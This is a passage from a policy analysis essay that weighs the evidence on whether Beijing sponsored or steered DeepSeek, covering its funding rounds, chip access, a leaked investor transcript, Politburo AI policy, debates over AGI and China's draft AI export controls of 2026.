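This is the best evidence that Beijing sponsored the company, and it matches the funding sign exactly, including the kind of fund. But the investment came more than a year after R1, when DeepSeek had plenty of other offers. Yicai Global reports that demand for the second round was overwhelming, and companies and private funds supplied nearly three-quarters of the money. An insurer or a broker that buys into the country's most sought-after start-up may simply expect a profit. The evidence for sponsorship would be stronger if the state investors had paid above the market price or invested when others would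 not, but neither seems to have happened.

Technology companies provided about 42% of the money across the two rounds, more than twice the state's 19%. Tencent alone invested 20 billion yuan. Schneider and Xu were therefore right about who could help most with funding, and DeepSeek avoided the loss of control that Code Smith feared from a corporate partner because of the terms of the first round.

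It is less clear whether the AI fund's holding amounts to a golden share. The holding is small, and it carries votes that the other new investors lacked. But a golden share gives its owner more power than its size implies, such as a veto or a board seat, and the reports mention neither. With 0.28% of the votes, the fund could not outvote Liang on anything. The second round also went through a partnership, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Yicai Global names the partnership's investors but not who votes its shares, so it is unclear whether the larger state holding carries any voting power.

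### Computing power and the leaked minutes

Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's chips in 2026 comes from a leak. In July, a 42-page transcript of a meeting between Liang and prospective investors spread on Chinese social media. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (Yao Yun, 2026) reports that someone used AI to transcribe a recording of nearly four hours, dated 20 May. The transcript does not distinguish between speakers and carries a warning about errors in names and numbers. Yao could not find a public copy of the audio.

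Even so, the transcript is probably genuine. Yao reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it to the newspaper National Business Daily. The company did not confirm it, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), but Liang's reported reaction amounts to an indirect admission. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that he was frustrated to see his remarks made public and told backers to hold off on the second funding round.

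In August, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* used the leak to describe Liang's dealings with Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. Huawei had apparently allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China.

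None of this looks like special treatment, but DeepSeek may still have received some. It is far smaller than Alibaba or Tencent, so 16,000 chips might be a generous share for its size. Huawei is a company, not a ministry, and outsiders don't know whether officials influenced the allocation.

Two other figures suggest the same. ifeng Tech's (凤凰网科技) *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of 20,000 "H" chips, presumably Nvidia's Hopper generation. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's stock at 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100, plus 30,000 H20s, which together equal about 28,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Neither number is reliable, so the apparent fall means little, but the stock should have grown a good deal if officials had been steering scarce chips to DeepSeek since R1.

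DeepSeek was also exposed to market prices for chips. While it was raising the second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. Zhidongxi gives this as one reason the company doubled its fundraising target. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek received government data on special terms.

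ChinaTalk judged that Liang had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", since he used phrases like "historic mission" to describe how China would escape its dependence on foreign chips. He told investors that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達* (2026) reports a milder phrase from the same meeting, a "historic window" for replacing foreign chips. That phrase describes an opportunity, which a company that struggles to buy Nvidia's products has commercial reasons to want. ChinaTalk also thought Liang did not want to be openly part of "China, Inc.", even though he saw value in agreeing with Beijing about technological self-reliance.

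Liang also apparently said that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek failed. ChinaTalk advised against taking this literally, because the Party has so much power over a small laboratory, and suggested that he wanted to assure investors he would manage their money carefully. The suggestion about investors is persuasive, but the argument from the Party's power is weaker, because being able to coerce a company doesn't mean the Party would rescue it. Liang made the remark in May, and state-owned companies have since invested nearly 30 billion yuan that they would lose if DeepSeek collapsed, so a rescue is more likely now than it was then.

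### Free adoption and paid contracts

After R1's release, government offices and companies across China connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. This looked like a state-backed roll-out, but it brought DeepSeek little money. Since the models are free to download, a city government that ran one on its own machines might pay for servers and a contractor to install the software, but DeepSeek would get nothing. ChinaTalk thought much of this adoption was a fad and concluded that DeepSeek's paying business customers must be buying access to models hosted on DeepSeek's servers.

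The Information reported that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That means it earned about 47 million yuan, or $7 million, in 2025, when officials were adopting R1. Even if all of that had come from the government, it would not have amounted to the kind of major contract that built Hikvision. The reports do not separate public from private customers, so the state may account for some of the growth in 2026.

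ChinaTalk's essay seems to contradict this when it says that access to R1 earned DeepSeek $562,027 on an average day in early 2025, which would come to about $205 million over a year. DeepSeek had published the daily figure as a theoretical maximum, calculated by pricing all use of its models at R1's rate, including use of its free chatbot.

### Control without ownership

Officials can direct a company without owning it or buying from it. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel, that High-Flyer was holding researchers' passports, and that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before they could meet its managers. The travel limits may have been the company's own precaution against leaks and poaching. If the report is right, the screening was state control over DeepSeek's business more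 than a year before any state fund held shares. Code Smith had predicted that fame would bring closer scrutiny, but none of the four signs would have revealed the screening.

The US House select committee on China went much further in April 2025, calling DeepSeek's connections to Chinese state interests "significant" and treating the company as an instrument of the Communist Party. If the committee was right, Beijing did not need to turn DeepSeek into a national champion after R1, because the company had those ties from the start.

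Several of the links the committee cites show only where DeepSeek is and whom Liang has known. The company's offices are in a subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou, along with those of many other firms. Liang studied under a professor whose research has military uses, but that is little evidence of who runs DeepSeek. The committee also mentions ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, and to state-linked hardware distributors, without showing that either had any say in the company. One of its notes cites a post on an investors' forum that connects DeepSeek's computing cluster to a state-linked distributor because both used the name "Firefly". The committee's evidence on smuggled chips and copying from American models may show that DeepSeek broke rules, but not that Beijing told it to.

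The committee's findings on ownership count against its own case. It traced 99% of DeepSeek's ownership to a partnership in which Liang held the majority, and its early funding to High-Flyer.

Its evidence on censorship is much stronger. Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the Party's line, and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids or suppresses answers on subjects such as Taiwan. The law also requires companies to hand over data when the authorities ask. This gives the state real control over DeepSeek, which matters to anyone who uses the app. But the same rules apply to Alibaba, Baidu and every other Chinese developer, so they are not evidence that the state had singled out DeepSeek.

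The committee also pointed to code on DeepSeek's login page that connected to China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, though it conceded that the extent of any data transfer was unconfirmed. In 2025 that suggested, at most, that China Mobile was a supplier to DeepSeek. China Mobile has since become one of the largest investors in the second funding round. Yicai Global puts its contribution at about 7.7% of the round, which amounts to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek.

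## Whether DeepSeek changed Beijing's AI policy

DeepSeek could have changed Beijing's national plans even if Beijing didn't give the company much money. The best evidence would be a budget or rule that officials would not have adopted without R1. Xi Jinping rarely speaks about AI at length in public, so ChinaTalk looked for clues in a Politburo meeting three months after R1's release.

### The study session of April 2025

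On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. At these two-hour meetings the leaders usually hear an academic lecture, and state media then publish a summary of Xi's closing remarks, known as a readout. An anonymous contributor analysed the April readout in ChinaTalk's *Xi Takes an AI Masterclass*.

The contributor considered DeepSeek the "obvious answer" to why the leaders were studying AI at that time. Before a study session, Party officials choose the lecturer, adjust the text to the leader's priorities and hold up to three rehearsals. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said the preparation took over three months. If the AI session took about as long to prepare, officials would have begun work in January, the month DeepSeek released R1.

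The dates barely allow for DeepSeek to have prompted the session. R1 came out 95 days before it, so officials would have had to start almost at once. If they waited for the fall in Nvidia's shares, they had 88 days, slightly less time than the professor needed. They may have worked faster, or they may have started in December in response to V3. But one professor's memory of a different session is weak evidence of when preparations for this one began, and the essay cites no official or document that links the session to DeepSeek.

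The essay also mentions a coincidence that points the other way. The session came about two years and five months after the launch of ChatGPT. The Politburo's previous session on AI, in October 2018, came two years and seven months after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. (The essay misdates the match to November 2016, which would make the interval less than two years.) Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the Politburo might have studied AI in 2025 even without DeepSeek.

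The choice of lecturer doesn't support the DeepSeek explanation either. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University specialises in computer vision and has increasingly worked on robotics. Leaders who mainly wanted to understand R1 would more likely have invited an expert on language models.

Xi's remarks are better evidence than the date. ChinaTalk compared the 2025 readout with the 2018 one and found much the same outlook. In both, Xi worried about China's weakness in basic research and foundational technology but was confident about its large market and supply of data. He wanted more talent and closer ties between research and industry. The 2025 readout calls for "self-strengthening", which in practice meant continuing to use industrial policy to replace foreign suppliers.

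Beijing emphasised applications more in 2025 than in 2018. Xi had called in 2018 for research oriented towards needs or problems, while the title of the 2025 readout included "application-orientation" alongside self-strengthening. ChinaTalk took this to mean spreading existing technology more than inventing new kinds. DeepSeek's cheap, capable model could have encouraged that shift, but the government had already included "AI+", its programme for using AI throughout the economy, in its 2024 work report.

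Xi's language on risk had changed more. He called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and proposed systems for monitoring the technology, warning of dangers early and responding to emergencies. Earlier policy statements had called only for a regulatory system or for "forward-looking" prevention. ChinaTalk noticed that Xi's language resembled documents that a new Chinese AI safety association had circulated at the Paris AI summit in February, and thought that top Party leaders were listening to safety-minded scientists such as Andrew Yao. On this reading, the new language came from a safety debate that began before R1. That debate had led to little action. The Party had promised a system of safety supervision in 2024, but ChinaTalk could find no substantive result.

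Xi also spoke for the first time in these sessions about helping poorer countries use AI, which he said could be an "international public good". DeepSeek's influence is easiest to imagine here, because developers in Indonesia, for example, could download R1 and build on it. But Xi did not mention open source by name.

ChinaTalk concluded that the session might not mark a change of policy, since such meetings usually settle and publicise views the leader already holds. Exceptions include a July 2023 session on military affairs, which came before a purge of generals, and a 2019 session on blockchain, which a ministry quoted in guidance two years later. The 2025 session therefore shows that AI was a high priority for Xi, but it does not show that DeepSeek was the reason.

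### Whether China is racing to AGI

If DeepSeek had changed what Beijing wanted from AI, the most likely new goal was AGI, which Liang had long said his company was pursuing. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in spring 2025, examined whether China was racing to build AGI. The anonymous author treated this as a question of whether officials expected AI to surpass people at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades, and wrote both sides of a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic".

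The Believer's best evidence from the government was a Politburo meeting in spring 2023, where leaders stressed developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The Skeptic replied that the term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* article explained the Politburo's phrase by contrasting specialised systems with ones that can do many tasks, and did not suggest that machines would outthink people. The industry ministry then funded "AGI" projects that aimed for data centres with 1,024 processors, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, and grouped AGI with the metaverse in the same funding round.

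The Believer and the Skeptic also disagreed about what DeepSeek had changed. The Believer pointed to Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic pointed to the government work report, on which Li had consulted Liang and others. The report repeated the AI+ initiative, called for wide use of large models, and mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers, so if Liang had argued for AGI, he apparently hadn't persuaded anyone.

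The Believer's other main argument was about money. Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, or $28 billion a year, while Stargate's backers in America intended to spend $100 billion. The bank's money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials, low-altitude aviation and other fields. Bank of China launched the programme in January 2025 with every major ministry present, which suggests planning well before R1. The government had set up the $47 billion third round of its semiconductor fund in May 2024, also well before R1, so neither programme can be a response to DeepSeek.

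The author judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, because there was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and there was no central project to build it. The author thought DeepSeek had mostly encouraged applications, with companies adding its models to products from WeChat to air conditioners.

The textual evidence supports this verdict better than the spending comparisons do. The author meant to judge only China's intentions, but a government can want AGI and lack the money or chips to pursue it on an American scale. The Skeptic tried to answer this objection by noting that China had added an estimated million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but had spread them across small ones. That may show a lack of belief in AGI, but it could equally have resulted from local governments and companies each building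 their own data centres.

In August 2025, China's cabinet published a fuller AI+ plan, and analysts drew opposite conclusions about AGI. In October, the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief (2025) argued that the plan tied frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and that AGI was now part of China's modernisation programme. About two weeks earlier, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had called the idea of a race misleading, arguing that Chinese strategy favoured long-term development over superintelligence.

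Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Zilan Qian's later ChinaTalk essay, *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises people to ask first what they mean by AGI and whose views they want to know. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A government that wants such systems in its factories could be pursuing AGI by the laboratories' definition without joining the race that the Believer described. In either case, AI+ is an older programme that Beijing expanded after DeepSeek's success.

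### The forecast about open source

DeepSeek created a different problem for Beijing by publishing its models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?*, published on 31 January 2025, asked how long the government would let DeepSeek keep publishing them.

Official support for open source long predated DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk traced it to a desire to rely less on foreign software. In the early 2000s the government backed Red Flag Linux as an alternative to Microsoft Windows. Later it promoted Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, to replace GitHub, an American site that the government struggled to censor. A Huawei executive warned in 2019 that without an open-source community of its own, China's software industry would be in great danger if something happened beyond its control. The leading policy plans supported open-source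 software in general but had not addressed open-source AI.

Schneider doubted that this support would last as models became more capable. He compared such models to guns, which the Chinese government does not let civilians buy, and asked whether it would let a model circulate freely once one person could use it to "shut the lights off in a city". He expected neither Beijing nor Western governments to allow that.

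By 2026 the official language had become warmer toward open source. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness", words missing from the readout fifteen months earlier. But in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) pointed out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security since at least 2014, and Webster thought they had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks, under way since June, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

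### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that cannot be exported or need an export licence. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of the business that holds it.

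Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives the details for models. The draft bans exports of models trained on "core" national data. It requires a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

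DeepSeek's V3 helps show how high the first two thresholds are. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The threshold is about 30 times higher, and V3's 671 billion parameters are a third of the 2 trillion size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is also below that limit. But Rong places it in the global top ten, so it would need a licence if DeepSeek had not already published its weights.

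The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases are not exempt, but they qualify for automatic licences. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted the commerce ministry describing this as 即报即出, roughly "export as soon as you file". Banned technologies can't be licensed, so the automatic licences presumably apply only to restricted ones. Foreigners may still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, but a company would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's own machines.

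DeepSeek has already gone through the interim procedure. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but in its announcement the ministry asks only for information about the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and the expected price. The account was also trying to reassure readers. Its post, reproduced in 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), begins with the rumour that China was about to stop AI exports.

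So far Schneider's forecast has not come true. Beijing has made it easier to release powerful open models than to export the same technology in other ways, and Asia Society reports that DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its weights. The draft also addresses a different danger from the one he described, because export rules can stop a model from leaving China but don't stop a person in China from downloading it and attacking a power grid.

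He was closer to the truth about the government's worries. According to a ministry spokesperson's answers on CCTV News (2026), the banned technologies include AI that generates and alters malicious code, because terrorists or other hostile groups might use it against critical infrastructure. Exporters of AI that helps find security flaws would need a licence. For general-purpose models, however, the thresholds are based on size and rank, which are only rough guides to danger. The top-ten test would always cover China's most competitive models, even harmless ones, which suggests that the government wants to protect a national asset as well as safety.

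Requiring a filing before release also makes it possible for officials to start refusing releases later. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. If Beijing replaced automatic licences with case-by-case decisions, Schneider's prediction could come true for exports without any new law.

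DeepSeek was probably not the immediate cause of the draft. Rong attributes much of its momentum to Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026, and the new registration rule covers such changes of control. DeepSeek and its imitators made foreigners want Chinese models, which gave Beijing more to protect, but the attempted sale of Manus exposed the gap in the rules.

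### Self-reliance and Huawei chips

Two research institutes reached different conclusions about how much DeepSeek mattered. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the period after R1 as a new era in Chinese AI policy. Singer and Sheehan argued that leaders tend to tighten control when they are confident about technology and the economy, and to loosen it when they are worried. In their account, DeepSeek had made leaders more confident about technology while the economy was still weak. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025), from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, treated DeepSeek as part of a much older effort to replace foreign technology.

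The two accounts are compatible, because Carnegie was explaining how strictly Beijing regulates AI, while MERICS was explaining what Beijing wants from the industry. The October draft gives Carnegie's argument some support, since one would expect leaders who think they have something worth guarding to tighten control of exports. MERICS better explains the spending and Xi's language about self-strengthening, which changed little after R1.

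DeepSeek's own use of Chinese hardware did change. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on those chips, which makes the chips easier for other companies to adopt. Both the traffic and the code involve answering users' requests, which is less demanding than training a new model.

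Officials seem to have had some part in the move. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's chips after it released R1, and that the company went back to Nvidia for training after repeated technical failures. If the report is right, DeepSeek's fame affected how the government treated it. But the policy behind the request was old. Beijing launched its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips.

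Those controls probably did more to move DeepSeek towards Huawei than official encouragement did. They made Nvidia's best chips scarce and very expensive in China, which gave DeepSeek a commercial reason to do what Beijing wanted. Where Huawei's chips were not good enough, as in training, DeepSeek kept using Nvidia's despite the government's wishes.
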